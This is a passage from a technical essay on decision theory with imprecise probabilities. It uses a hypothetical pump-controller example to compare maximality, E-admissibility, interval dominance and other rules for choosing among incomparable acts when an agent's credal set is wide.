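# Paralysis and tie-breaking in agents with wide credal sets

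## Why an agent might hold a set of probabilities, and what happens when the set is wide

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose among acts when it does not know which state the world is in. Each act has an outcome in each state, and a utility is a number that measures how good that outcome is by the agent's own standards. An agent that also has a probability for every state can compute an act's expected utility by multiplying the act's utility in each state by that state's probability and adding the products. The orthodox rule is to perform an act with the highest expected utility.

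The theory of imprecise probabilities represents an agent's uncertainty by a set of probability distributions, those the agent treats as compatible with its evidence, rather than by a single distribution. The philosopher Isaac Levi called this a credal set; other authors call it a representor. An act has an expected utility under each distribution, and so a range of expected utilities across the set. *Reversible Imprecise Markov Chains* (2025) uses the usual definitions, in which the lower expectation is the minimum over the set and the upper expectation is the maximum. Technical work mostly assumes that the set is closed and convex, meaning it includes its boundary and every weighted average of its members. Levi included the averages because he thought an agent undecided between two distributions should not rule out the compromises between them.

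### The pumping station

Suppose an agent controls a pumping station with a fault in either the valve or the sensor. The probability that the fault is in the valve is p, and the agent's evidence fits every value of p from 0.25 to 0.75. The agent can choose among four acts.

| Act | Utility if valve | Utility if sensor | Expected utility | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: replace the valve (irreversible) | 100 | 0 | 100p | 25 to 75 |
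| B: recalibrate the sensor (reversible) | 0 | 100 | 100 − 100p | 25 to 75 |
| C: run at reduced flow | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| N: do nothing | 24 | 52 | 52 − 28p | 31 to 45 |

Each expected utility is linear in p, so its highest and lowest values occur at the ends of the interval. For example, N has an expected utility of 45 at p = 0.25 and 31 at p = 0.75.

Acts have to be compared under each distribution in the set, because their ranges don't show which act is better at a given p. A and B have the same range, but their values are equal only at p = 0.5, and where one is worth 75 the other is worth 25. If replacing the valve brought a bonus of 1 whichever part was faulty, its range would become 26 to 76. That overlaps almost entirely with the old range, yet the act with the bonus would be better than the act without it at every p.

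Two acts are incomparable when each has the higher expected utility under some distribution in the set. Every pair of acts in the pumping station example is incomparable. A beats B when p is above 0.5 and beats C when p is above 0.4. B beats C when p is below 0.6. N beats C when p is below 3/7 (about 0.43), beats A when p is below about 0.41, and beats B when p is above 2/3.

### Why not pick one number

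A designer can write p = 0.5 into the controller, but the evidence does not favour 0.5 over 0.6 or 0.4, and the choice of act may depend on which value is used. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) gives another example, the probability that the world will be over four degrees warmer on average by 2080. An answer of 0.75 may be reasonable, but it is hard to see what could make it better than 0.7497. Weirich's *Rational Choice Using Imprecise Probabilities and Utilities* describes a graduate who is deciding whether to enter medical school and has too little information to put a precise figure on her chances of success.

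Levi addressed the problem in a 1974 paper, reprinted as Levi, *On Indeterminate Probabilities* (2016). In a later passage, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix*, he argued that on some evidence a determinate probability would be "unwarranted and arbitrary". He noted that an agent who refuses to give a number need not be confused about their own mind. Levi (1999), in *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities*, therefore distinguished two cases. An agent's probability is imprecise when the agent is committed to a single number but cannot say what it is, though better introspection or careful questioning might recover it. It is indeterminate when the agent recognises several distributions as permissible and is not committed to a single number. Only indeterminacy gives a lasting reason to reason with a set, because imprecision is a problem of measurement.

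A single number also hides how much evidence stands behind it. Someone who has watched a coin land a hundred times, with heads on about half the tosses, has a well-founded probability of 0.5 for heads. Someone who knows nothing about another coin may also say 0.5, by symmetry. With credal sets the two cases look different: the first person's set assigns heads only the value 0.5, the second person's assigns it everything from 0 to 1. Evidence can also be plentiful and still fail to fix a number, as when two equally reliable witnesses report opposite biases. (For that reason the width of the interval is a poor gauge of the amount of evidence. Conflict widens it as readily as ignorance does.)

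Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 urn example suggests that people respond to this difference. The urn holds thirty red marbles and sixty that are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and on "not red" than on "not blue". The first preference requires red to be more probable than blue and the second requires the reverse, so no single distribution yields both. A set in which the probability of blue runs from 0 to 2/3 can accommodate both preferences, given a suitable decision rule. The evidence is suggestive at best. Some experiments find the pattern rarer than textbooks imply, and Al-Najjar and Weinstein have explained it as ordinary suspicion that whoever offers a bet has rigged it.

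One better defence of single probabilities is that the agent should adopt the least committal distribution its evidence allows, which is roughly the flattest. But flatness depends on how one describes the quantity. A flat distribution over a variable is not flat over its reciprocal, and the two may describe the same thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the time that ice stays in a cloud and the rate at which it falls. A modeller who tries to be neutral about one therefore ends up favouring some values of the other. Another defence is that the two coins differ in how far the next toss would move the probability. This is true, and a single distribution can record it, but it gives a maximiser of expected utility no reason to prefer a bet on the tested coin.

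Peter Walley, whose book *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991) did much to establish the field of imprecise probability, wrote that where there is little or no information, we cannot expect reasoning to reveal a most probable hypothesis or "a uniquely reasonable course of action". The economist Truman Bewley derived sets of probabilities from preferences. In *Knightian decision theory. Part I* (2002), first circulated in 1986, he dropped the axiom of completeness, which requires an agent to prefer one of any two options or be indifferent between them. He kept the other standard axioms, with some adjustment, and proved that the agent's preferences then correspond to a closed convex set of probability distributions. The agent prefers one option to another exactly when its expected value is higher under every distribution in the set.

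More recently, Anthony DiGiovanni has defended indeterminate beliefs for people who want to do good impartially for everyone their acts affect. His essays on the challenge of unawareness start from the fact that a person choosing an act has not thought of many of its consequences, or has thought of them only vaguely. He concludes that an impartial person in this position has no non-arbitrary reason to prefer any decision to any other, a stronger conclusion than most defenders of credal sets draw.

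The practical argument for using credal sets in AI agents is that a system that can change things in the world should not act boldly on a probability its evidence does not support. Machine-learning papers more often argue that a single probability can misrepresent the evidence than that an agent should therefore be cautious. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) recommends credal sets where data are scarce or conflicting, and *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) treats them as a simple representation of the uncertainty that no single distribution captures. Caution requires two further steps. First, the width of the set has to track the evidence. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) points out that existing predictors derive the set from disagreement among models trained on the same data, so the training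 procedure determines its width. Second, the decision rule has to make the agent more cautious when the set is wide. The same paper observes that the standard rules hedge against ignorance of the true distribution but may still accept a severe risk whose probability is known. At the pumping station, a wide set removes the controller's reason to think that replacing the valve is best, but does not prohibit the replacement.

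### Incomparable is different from equally good

The controller is undecided between A and B, which the philosopher Mark Kaplan distinguished from being indifferent. An indifferent agent has determined that the options are equally preferable, and the controller has made no such determination.

If the credal set contains only p = 0.5, A and B are equally good, worth 50 each, and a bonus of 1 for A settles the choice, 51 against 50. If the set is the interval from 0.25 to 0.75, the same bonus leaves the acts incomparable, because the improved A is worth 26 and B is worth 75 at p = 0.25, while A is worth 76 and B is worth 25 at p = 0.75. A would need a bonus of more than 50 to beat B under every distribution in the set.

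Bales, Cohen and Handfield, in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, apply the test to cases where the difficulty comes from the values of the outcomes instead of their probabilities. In one, you can save your mother from a flood or your father from an avalanche, but not both. You then remember that the government offers free grief counselling only to relatives of flood victims. Counselling is worth having, so if the two rescues were equally good, you would be required to save your father and get the counselling. Hardly anyone would accept that. In the other case, you have no preference between bowling and a picnic, and you still have none when the tram fare to the picnic rises by ten cents.

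An economist who infers preferences from choices alone may doubt that incomparability can be distinguished from indifference. As Bewley puts the doubt, a person who has chosen x over y either will or will not take a small bribe to switch, and neither response seems to leave room for incomparability. Bewley replies that not every choice expresses a preference. The question is easier for an artificial agent with an explicit credal set, because a designer can check whether each act has the higher expected utility under some probability distribution in the set.

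The distinction matters for any rule that picks between A and B. Such a rule is usually called a tie-breaker, which is misleading. Picking either of two tied acts loses no expected utility, but picking between incomparable acts can be a large mistake under some distributions the agent takes seriously. For example, an agent that chooses A forgoes 50 units of expected utility if p is 0.25.

### Widening the set

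More acts are in contention as the set widens. At p = 0.5, A and B tie at 50 and both beat C, at 40, and N, at 38. If p ranges from 0.45 to 0.55, A and B become incomparable, but each beats C and N throughout the range. If p ranges from 0.35 to 0.65, C is also in contention, because at either end one of the two repairs is worth only 35. N is not, because B beats it at every p in that range. Once the range extends from one third to two thirds, N is in contention too, and no act beats any other under every distribution.

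As the interval widens, the payoffs stay the same, but the agent's beliefs and utilities exclude fewer acts. They exclude two of the four acts with the narrowest interval and none with the full interval from 0.25 to 0.75, at least under maximality, the rule that permits every act unless a single other act beats it under all the distributions (E-admissibility is stricter). Something other than the beliefs must then select among the remaining acts. Bewley acknowledges that, in his own theory, one cannot predict an agent's decisions from its preferences, and that its choices among incomparable alternatives would be arbitrary without some added assumption. The wider the set, the more the agent's conduct depends on that assumption, which invites the charge that the set contributes nothing to the decision.

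Experience often narrows a wide set. Suppose the controller runs a diagnostic whose result is three times as likely if the valve is at fault as if the sensor is. The odds that the valve is at fault triple under every distribution, so a probability of 0.25 becomes 0.5 and 0.75 becomes 0.9. But if an agent starts from total ignorance, with p anywhere from 0 to 1, the same diagnostic leaves its set unchanged, because 0 stays at 0, 1 stays at 1, and every value between them is still the result of updating some starting value. Philosophers call this belief inertia. Walley accepted that total ignorance is a trivial state with no practical use, and said that agents can learn if their sets fall a little short of it.

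New evidence can also widen a set, an effect called dilation. The philosopher Roger White imagines a fair coin with a statement on one side and its negation on the other. Whichever is true is on the heads side, but paint hides which side that is, and you have no idea whether the statement is true. The coin lands with the statement facing up. It has landed heads if the statement is true and tails if it is false, so your probability for heads spreads from exactly 0.5 to the whole interval from 0 to 1. The same would happen if the negation came up. A designer therefore cannot assume that further observation will keep reducing the number of acts left open to an agent.

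### Two meanings of paralysis

Critics describe the result as paralysis. Jon Williamson argued in 2010 that incomparability leaves the holder of a credal set unable to decide, and that this exposes a flaw in the theory of belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that incomparability is one of the things the theory was meant to represent. That seems right as a point about belief, but an agent such as a pump controller still has to act within the next minute.

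"Paralysis" can mean that the decision rule gives no guidance or that the agent fails to act, and either can happen without the other. At the pumping station, maximality permits all four acts and provides no basis for choosing among them, but the controller may still act without hesitating. If its software selects the first permitted act in alphabetical order, it will immediately perform act A, which is to replace the valve and can't be undone.

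In the second condition, the agent does not move. Bewley describes an investor who takes up a new opportunity only if its expected value is positive under every one of a large set of distributions, and who therefore seldom does so. His status-quo rule gives definite guidance, which is to carry on as before. A controller whose current course is N would stay at N under this rule, because no other act is better across the whole interval. An engineer who measured paralysis by the hours a controller stood still would detect this second agent but miss the one that replaces valves in alphabetical order.

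## Finding which acts the credal set leaves open

A tie-breaker chooses from a list of acts, so a designer first has to decide which rule draws up the list. The usual candidates are interval dominance, maximality and E-admissibility. Write E_p(f) for the expected utility of act f when the distribution is p. Given a closed credal set, the rules leave f open on these conditions:

- Interval dominance: max E_p(f) ≥ min E_p(g) for every other act g, where the maximum and the minimum each run over the whole credal set.
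- Maximality: for every other act g, there is a p in the credal set with E_p(f) ≥ E_p(g).
- E-admissibility: there is a p in the credal set with E_p(f) ≥ E_p(g) for every other act g.

Interval dominance compares only the ranges of acts' expected utilities, and rejects an act when its highest expected utility is below another act's lowest. An act is maximal if, for each rival, some distribution in the credal set gives it at least as high an expected utility as that rival. This distribution can vary from rival to rival, whereas E-admissibility (the E stands for expectation) requires a single distribution under which the act does at least as well as every rival.

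Troffaes (2007), in *Decision Making Under Uncertainty Using Imprecise Probabilities*, proves that every E-admissible act is maximal and that interval dominance leaves every maximal act open. If f is E-admissible, then at some p it is at least as good as every other act, so that p satisfies the condition for maximality against each g. If f is maximal, then for any g there is some p at which E_p(f) ≥ E_p(g). The highest expected utility of f is at least E_p(f), and the lowest expected utility of g is at most E_p(g). The highest for f is therefore at least the lowest for g, so interval dominance leaves f open.

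Interval dominance, maximality and E-admissibility can each leave open a different set of acts. In Troffaes's example, a coin lands heads with a probability between 0.28 and 0.7, and an agent chooses among six gambles, one of which pays 2.35 either way. Interval dominance leaves five open, rejecting only a gamble whose expected value never exceeds 2.3 and so is always below the sure 2.35. Maximality leaves four. It also rejects a gamble that pays 4.1 on heads and loses 0.3 on tails, because another, which pays 4 on heads and nothing on tails, has a slightly higher expected value throughout the set. E-admissibility leaves three. It also rejects the sure 2.35, because at every probability in the set some other gamble has a higher expected value, even though no single gamble beats it throughout.

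### The pumping station under each rule

At the pumping station, p ranges from 0.25 to 0.75. Of the four acts, C has the highest minimum expected utility, 40. Interval dominance rejects any act whose maximum expected utility is below 40. The maximum is 75 for A and B and 45 for N, so all four acts stay open.

To apply maximality, the controller needs the difference in expected value between each pair of acts under the same p, and checking the two ends of the interval is again enough.

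| Difference in expected utility | At p = 0.25 | At p = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| A − B | −50 | 50 |
| A − C | −15 | 35 |
| A − N | −20 | 44 |
| B − C | 35 | −15 |
| B − N | 30 | −6 |
| C − N | −5 | 9 |

Every row changes sign, so maximality also leaves all four open.

E-admissibility leaves only A and B. A is best when p is 0.5 or above, and B is best when p is 0.5 or below. At any p, the better of these two repairs is worth at least 50, while reduced flow (C) is worth 40 and doing nothing (N) is worth at most 45, so C and N are never best.

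Narrowing the interval can shorten all three lists.

| Range of p | Interval dominance | Maximality | E-admissibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 to 0.75 | A, B, C, N | A, B, C, N | A, B |
| 0.35 to 0.65 | A, B, C, N | A, B, C | A, B |
| 0.45 to 0.55 | A, B | A, B | A, B |
| 0.55 to 0.65 | A | A | A |

When p lies between 0.55 and 0.65, A is worth at least 55. B is worth at most 45, C is worth 40 and N at most 36.6, so a comparison of ranges is enough to settle the matter. The controller needs no tie-breaker and replaces the valve. (It may still be wrong. The probability that the fault is in the sensor is somewhere between 0.35 and 0.45, and the replacement is irreversible.)

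The width of the interval alone does not determine how many acts stay on the list. The intervals from 0.45 to 0.55 and from 0.55 to 0.65 are equally wide, but only the first straddles p = 0.5, where the ranking of A and B reverses. At this station, that is the only crossing point that matters under E-admissibility. A diagnostic that narrowed the interval from 0.25–0.75 to 0.35–0.65 would leave a controller using E-admissibility with the same two repairs, whereas a controller using maximality could rule out doing nothing. Narrowing the credal set never adds an act to the list under any of these rules, as Troffaes notes, though it can under the worst-case rule.

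### Computing the list

Over a credal set bounded by linear constraints, an expected utility is lowest at an extreme point, or corner, of the set. To test whether g beats f everywhere, a program therefore subtracts f's payoffs from g's and checks that the expected difference is positive at every corner. The credal set for the pumping station has two corners, p = 0.25 and p = 0.75.

With more states, there can be too many corners to list. Utkin and Augustin (2005), in *Powerful algorithms for decision making under partial prior information*, report that m states can give as many as m! corners, which is over three and a half million for ten states. Linear programming, a standard method for optimising a weighted sum under linear constraints, finds the lowest value without listing the corners.

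Checking only the corners of a credal set can miss E-admissible acts. Suppose reduced flow were worth 55 instead of 40. C would then be the best act whenever p was between 0.45 and 0.55, although B is best at one end of the credal interval and A at the other. *Finite Approximations To Coherent Choice* (Troffaes, 2007) shows more generally that adding averages of the distributions in a set never changes which acts are maximal, but can change which are E-admissible.

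Utkin and Augustin's method takes one act at a time and searches the credal set for a distribution that supports it. The unknowns are the probabilities of the states, and the constraints are those that define the credal set, plus one for each rival act, requiring the chosen act to be at least as good. The program maximizes the sum of the probabilities, z, which is capped at 1. The act is E-admissible exactly when z reaches 1. With C at its original value of 40, p would have to be at most 0.4 for C to match A and at least 0.6 for C to match B. For N, p would have to be at most about 0.41 and at least two thirds. No value of p meets both conditions for either act, so the method rejects C and N.

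When the corners are known, a footnote in the same paper suggests a shortcut of collecting the corners at which the act is best and taking the averages between them. This fails on the altered station, where C is best at neither corner, so the collection is empty and the method would wrongly reject C. A designer should use the full program.

Testing a fine grid of distributions instead is rarely practical. Troffaes calculates an upper bound on how many distributions are needed to approximate an arbitrary credal set. With twelve states and a total error of 0.1 across the probabilities, the bound is above 10¹⁵. He stresses that this is a worst case and that problems with more structure may need far fewer.

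The amount of computation also depends on the number of acts, n. Troffaes counts 2n lowest and highest expected utilities for interval dominance, n² − n lowest differences for maximality, and n linear programs for E-admissibility. The counts are 8, 12 and 4 for the four acts at the pumping station, and 200, 9,900 and 100 for a hundred acts. These operations do not all take the same amount of computation, since each E-admissibility program has a constraint for every act. Troffaes recommends interval dominance as a first filter because it takes little computation and never rejects an act that the stricter rules would keep. He does not recommend it as the final rule for sequential decisions, because it does not work with dynamic programming, which solves such problems stage by stage.

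With very many acts, even n² comparisons are impractical. Carranza Alarcón and Nguyen (2022), in *Skeptical inferences in multi-label ranking with sets of probabilities*, study a classifier that ranks labels from most to least relevant, so every possible ranking is an act. Ten labels give 3,628,800 rankings and about 13 trillion ordered pairs. They prove that comparing two rankings depends only on the pairs of labels the rankings order differently, so one calculation can settle several comparisons, six in their example with four labels. They regard E-admissibility as harder to compute than maximality. It requires fewer programs by Troffaes's count, but with ten labels each program has a constraint for each of the 3.6 million rankings.

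### How long the list gets in larger problems

The published benchmarks don't show how many acts maximality usually leaves open when there are hundreds to choose from. *Improving and benchmarking of algorithms for decision making with lower previsions* (2019) compares the running times of algorithms for maximality on randomly generated problems, but the generator fixes the proportion of maximal acts in advance. For most of the algorithms, running time varies with that proportion. *Improving and benchmarking of algorithms for Γ-maximin, Γ-maximax and interval dominance* (2021) extends the work to other rules and also uses randomly generated acts. Counts such as Troffaes's four gambles out of six come from examples built to separate the rules, so they are weak evidence of what is typical.

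The two lists can differ greatly in length. For example, the pump controller could also have a dial that divides its repair effort between the valve and the sensor, with settings k from 3 to 97. Setting k pays k − 1 if the fault is in the valve and 99 − k if it is in the sensor. Any two settings are worth the same at p = 0.5, and their ranking reverses there, so neither beats the other across the whole credal set. Neither A nor B beats any setting across the whole set either. Maximality therefore leaves open all 95 settings as well as A and B. (It now rejects C and N, because the middle setting pays 49 whichever part is faulty.) E-admissibility leaves open only A and B, since at every p one of the full repairs is worth at least 1 more than any setting of the dial. A finer dial would lengthen maximality's list without limit and leave E-admissibility's unchanged.

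This example is contrived, but many real controllers have a continuous setting between two extremes. Anyone building one should count the acts that maximality leaves open in the controller's own decision problems before assuming that it rules out many.

### Is an act that is best nowhere still worth considering?

Levi formulated E-admissibility and has defended it with Teddy Seidenfeld and others. *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, by Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues including Levi, illustrates the disagreement with what is in effect the pumping station example without N. Its three acts have the payoffs of A, B and C divided by a hundred, and the probability has the same range. Maximality leaves all three acts open, but E-admissibility rejects the one that pays 0.4 for sure.

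The case against C is that, whatever p is, either A or B is worth at least 10 more. Maximality still permits C because it rules out an act only if a single alternative is better under every distribution in the credal set, and neither A nor B is. The controller could even get the advantage without knowing p, since a fair coin toss between the repairs is worth 50 at every p. Once such mixed acts are available, the two rules agree about a closed credal set.

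Schervish and colleagues add a subtler argument. They describe two credal sets over three states that differ by a single point on the boundary. One act ties for best at that point and is best nowhere else in either set. E-admissibility leaves this act open only if the set contains the point. Maximality gives the same answer for both sets, even when mixed acts are available, so it does not reflect everything the agent believes. The argument is sound, but it needs a set that lacks part of its boundary, so a designer who specifies closed intervals won't run into the problem. The familiar test of exploitability doesn't favour either rule, because Schervish and colleagues also prove that under both rules no finite collection of bets, each of which the agent strictly favours over not betting, adds up to a certain loss.

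Walley favoured maximality. He started from the prices an agent would pay for gambles and used the set of distributions to represent those prices. As Troffaes explains the approach, an agent strictly prefers one act to another if it would pay something to swap the second for the first. A controller that has chosen C would not pay to swap it for A, because it expects to lose 15 by the swap at p = 0.25, or for B, because it expects to lose 15 at p = 0.75. It therefore strictly prefers no other pure act to C. Anyone who still rejects C is telling the controller that it chose wrongly without being able to name the act it should have chosen.

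Another, more ordinary reason to want C on the list is that it is a hedge. It guarantees an expected utility of 40, while either repair might be worth 25. In *Indeterminate permissibility and choiceworthy options*, Bales (2017) discusses an option with the same profile, ranked second of three on each of two rankings. He sees some force in the argument that an option that is never best cannot be worth choosing, but also in the argument that choosing it may be legitimate hedging. He leaves the reader to decide between them.

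Some hedges are poor, though. Bales also describes Bertha, who enters a cabinet from which someone will emerge who may or may not count as Bertha. She can take $100 beforehand, have $1,000 go to whoever emerges, or have $50.01 paid at both times. If the person who emerges is Bertha, the divided payment gives her two cents more than the $100. If not, it gives her $49.99 less. Maximality would still leave it open, because the rule ignores the size of the differences. N, at the pumping station, is a less extreme case. At p = 0.75, it is worth 6 more than B, the weakest act at that probability, and 44 less than A. Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin (2018), in *Quantifying Degrees of E-admissibility in Decision Making with Imprecise Probabilities*, offer a compromise that lets the designer set how far a maximal act may fall short of E-admissibility.

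If a controller may randomise and cares only about expected utility, the case for E-admissibility seems to me stronger than the case for maximality.

However, if a controller has to commit to one act and will later apply a cautious tie-breaker, filtering by E-admissibility first can change which act it chooses. The worst-case rule would choose C at this station, but it cannot if E-admissibility has already eliminated C.

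### What "left open" means

Suppose the controller uses E-admissibility and its software returns the list "A, B". Writers on credal sets disagree about what the controller can conclude from such a list.

Many people treat the set of maximal acts as a list of permissions. The forum question *What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities / decision rules?* states maximality as the rule that you may choose any option that you don't disprefer to something else. On this reading, the controller may replace the valve because that option's label, A, comes first in the alphabet, and an inspector who later checks whether the act was permitted can conclude that it was.

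Decadt, Erreygers and colleagues (2022), in *Decision-making with E-admissibility given a finite assessment of choices*, interpret the list more cautiously. When several options remain, they take the model to rule out the other options but to contain too little information to choose among those left. A controller built on this reading has reason to run a diagnostic or ask an operator. If it must act within a minute and can do neither, the list doesn't help it choose among the remaining options.

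Rinard's *A Decision Theory for Imprecise Probabilities* (2015) borrows from a theory of vague words. On that theory, it is indeterminate whether a borderline patch is red, because the patch is red on some ways of making "red" precise and not on others. Rinard treats each distribution in the credal set as one way of making the agent's opinion precise. An act is determinately permissible if it is permissible under every distribution, and determinately impermissible if it is impermissible under every distribution. If the distributions disagree, as they do about A and B at the pumping station, it is indeterminate whether the act is permissible. C and N are determinately impermissible because at every p one of the repairs is better, and E-admissibility rules them out too.

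An engineer might program the controller to perform only determinately permissible acts. This station has no such acts, so the controller would stand idle. But standing idle is N, which is determinately impermissible.

Robert Williams's principle, as Bales presents it, avoids this problem. The agent should choose among the determinately permissible options if there are any. Otherwise, any indeterminately permissible option is worth choosing, so the controller may perform A or B. Williams argues that nobody can criticise such a choice from a neutral standpoint, because a critic would have to set aside the distributions that favour it.

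Bales replies with a counterexample. Alice enters the cabinet, and it is indeterminate whether the person who comes out is Alice. That person can receive $20,000, receive $1, or watch Alice's brother Bob receive $100,000. Alice hates Bob, but feels a family duty to him when she is there to see him paid. If the person who comes out is Alice, she ranks Bob's $100,000 first, the $20,000 second and the $1 last. If it is someone else, Alice does not care what the stranger receives, so the $20,000 and the $1 tie for first. The $1 is therefore among the best options on one way of settling who comes out, and Williams's principle allows it. Yet the $20,000 is at least as good either way, and much better if the person is Alice.

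The same thing can happen to a pump controller. Suppose its options also include a harsher recalibration, worth 105 if the sensor is at fault and −15 if the valve is. At p = 0.25 it is worth 75, the same as B, and at every higher p it is worth less than B. Both E-admissibility and maximality leave it open because of that one tie. Bales's remedy is to reject any option if another is at least as good on every way of settling the matter and better on at least one. For a controller, this means finding and removing such options before any tie-breaker runs.

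With that check in place, a controller that follows Williams may act the same way at the station as one that treats E-admissibility as a list of permissions, but the inspector's report would differ. The inspector can report that the credal set permitted the valve replacement on the permissive reading. On Rinard's reading, there is no fact about whether the set permitted it, and any justification for the replacement must come from the rule that picked A over B.

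## Narrowing the acts left open before breaking ties

Under E-admissibility, one supporting distribution is enough to keep an act open. The act stays open whether it is best across half the credal set or at a single point, and whether it wins by 1 or by 50. Several authors have tried to use these differences to shorten the list before a tie-breaker runs. Each method needs an input that the credal set does not contain, such as a limit on the number of acts or a view about how much is at stake.

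### How much of the set supports an act

Jansen and colleagues score an E-admissible act by the size of the region of the credal set in which it is best. They picture the credal set as a committee of experts, each holding one distribution, so the score reflects how far apart two experts can be while both still rank the act first. A program finds the two distributions in that region that differ most in the probability of some state, and this difference is the act's maximal extent.

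At the pumping station, A is best from p = 0.5 to 0.75 and B from 0.25 to 0.5. Both have an extent of 0.25, so the score doesn't separate them. Jansen and colleagues give an example where two of the acts have the payoffs of A and B divided by a hundred, but p runs from 0.3 to 0.8. The extents are 0.3 and 0.2, which they take as an argument for the first act. Their interval is the station's moved up by 0.05. If the station's interval were moved down by 0.05 instead, B would have the larger extent by the same margin, so a designer who cannot justify the ends of the interval to within 0.05 should not use this score to choose between the repairs.

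The maximal extent measures a region only along its longest direction, so with three or more states, a long, thin region can score as high as a much larger one. Jansen and colleagues therefore add a measure called the uniform extent. It is the largest amount by which any one state's probability can rise or fall from a starting distribution, with the other states sharing the adjustment equally, without leaving the region. The starting distribution is whichever one in the region makes this amount largest. With two states, the uniform extent is always half the maximal extent (0.125 for each repair), so it can't break the tie either.

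An act's extent also depends on which other acts are available. Suppose the controller could replace the valve together with its housing, for a payoff of 110 if the valve is at fault and −20 if the sensor is. This beats A when p is above two thirds, so A's extent shrinks to about 0.17 while B's stays at 0.25. B now has the larger extent, although the evidence about the fault is the same and some kind of valve replacement is still best over half the interval. Listing several variants of one repair divides its extent among them, much as similar candidates split a vote.

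No distribution in the credal set makes C or N best, so both have an extent of zero. Jansen and colleagues offer a graded test for such acts, which they call Eε-admissibility. An act passes if, for each rival, the credal set contains a distribution under which the act does at least as well, and no two of these distributions are more than ε apart. With ε at zero the test is E-admissibility, and with a large enough ε it is maximality. For C, the closest such distributions are p = 0.4 (against A) and p = 0.6 (against B), a gap of 0.2. The gap for N is about 0.26. (Jansen and colleagues add up the differences over all states, which doubles both figures.) A limit of 0.23 would therefore keep A, B and C and reject N. This suits a designer who wants the hedge, C, to reach a cautious tie-breaker, but there is no evidence for choosing 0.23 over 0.19, which would reject C as well.

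### Keeping a fixed number of acts

If a human operator makes the final choice, the number of acts left to choose from may matter more than the exact reasons for keeping them. In *Regret-Based Budgeted Decision Rules Under Severe Uncertainty*, Nakharutai, Destercke and Troffaes (2024) let the designer set the maximum number of acts the rule may return, which they call a budget. The rule then selects acts by regret, which is the most expected utility the agent could gain, under any distribution in the credal set, by swapping its act for another.

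| Act held | Regret against A | Against B | Against C | Against N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 50 | 15 | 20 |
| B | 50 | – | 15 | 6 |
| C | 35 | 35 | – | 5 |
| N | 44 | 30 | 9 | – |

The rule has two versions, both involving an imaginary opponent who picks one of the discarded acts. In the minimax version, the agent first commits to one of the retained acts, and the opponent then picks the discarded act that causes the most regret. In the maximin version, the opponent picks first, and the agent then picks the retained act that minimizes the regret. Both versions retain the group of acts for which the final regret is smallest.

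The two versions give the same results at the station. With a budget of one, they keep C, whose greatest regret is 35, compared with 44 for N and 50 for either repair. With a budget of two, they keep A and B, which lowers the greatest regret to 15, and with a budget of three they drop only N. So an operator who asks for one suggestion is told to run at reduced flow (C), but would not see that option after asking for two. Nakharutai and colleagues find the same pattern in an example with five acts, and point out that a program therefore cannot build the best list by adding one act at a time.

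Any budget smaller than the number of undominated acts excludes some of them. At the station, that means any budget below four. More surprisingly, the minimax version can also retain a dominated act. In one example with six acts and three states, only two acts are undominated. With a budget of three, the minimax version adds an act with payoffs of 2, 7 and 2, although another act on the list has payoffs of 7, 8 and 2. It does so because the agent's committed act has its two largest regrets against these two acts, and retaining them makes them unavailable to the opponent. The maximin version returns only the two undominated acts.

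Both versions always return at least one undominated act, and with a budget of one they return only undominated acts. According to Nakharutai and colleagues, the maximin version very often, but not always, does the same with larger budgets. It is harder to compute because part of the calculation is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly, though the calculation is manageable for small budgets. A designer can avoid returning dominated acts by removing them first and applying either version to the rest.

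### Letting the stakes set the width

In *Confidence and decision*, Brian Hill (2013) makes the credal set depend on the decision. He starts from the maxim that the more is at stake, the more confidence an agent needs in a probability judgement before relying on it. The agent's beliefs form a confidence ranking, which Hill (2022) describes as a nested family of sets of distributions. A small set reflects everything the agent is inclined to believe, including hunches, while a large set reflects only the judgements the agent holds with great confidence.

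Climate science reports beliefs in roughly this form. Hill (2025), in *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Policy Making*, cites an assessment of equilibrium climate sensitivity, the long-run warming that follows a doubling of carbon dioxide. The assessment places this warming above 1.5°C with high confidence, but below 5°C with only medium confidence. By Hill's maxim, a policy with modest stakes could rely on both limits, while one with very high stakes might have to rely on the lower limit alone.

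To apply the method, a designer records the controller's beliefs at several levels of confidence, decides how much confidence the stakes require, and applies an ordinary decision rule to the credal set for that level. Suppose the controller is sure that p lies between 0.25 and 0.75 and fairly confident that it lies between 0.35 and 0.65. It also has a weak reason, from the valve's service history, to think that p is between 0.55 and 0.65. In a low-stakes choice it may use this narrowest range, which leaves only A open. At intermediate stakes it uses the range from 0.35 to 0.65, and maximality leaves A, B and C open. At high stakes it uses the full range, and all four acts stay open. With a fixed credal set, multiplying every payoff by a thousand would leave the same acts open.

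The designer still has to say what counts as high stakes. *Incomplete preferences and confidence* (Hill, 2016) gives axioms for a class of models that differ on this point. Because a valve replacement is irreversible, a designer might require the full interval for any comparison involving A and allow the narrow one elsewhere. B and C would then each beat N, and A, B and C would stay open. Mixing intervals this way cannot produce a cycle of preferences, because every preference holds throughout the narrowest interval.

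In a low-stakes choice, this method can narrow the options to a single act, but only if the agent has some reason to lean one way. If the narrower intervals were all centred on 0.5, A and B would both remain open at every level of confidence. The method helps less in high-stakes choices by design, because Hill's theory leaves the agent's preference indeterminate whenever its confidence falls short of what the stakes require. How to choose in that situation is treated as a separate question. In *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making*, Hill (2019) defends the approach for policy making under severe uncertainty, where the stakes are often high and agents following it will often face that situation.

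### Grading the comparison

In an August 2026 reply to DiGiovanni's essays on unawareness, Magnus Vinding proposed that comparisons between acts should come in degrees. He accepts sets of probabilities but argues that an agent can still have reason to favour an act when the distributions in the set disagree about it.

His illustrative formula uses the range of each act's expected utility. If one act dominates another, it is better to degree 1. Otherwise, the degree to which f is better than g is

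(midpoint of f − midpoint of g) / (half-width of f + half-width of g).

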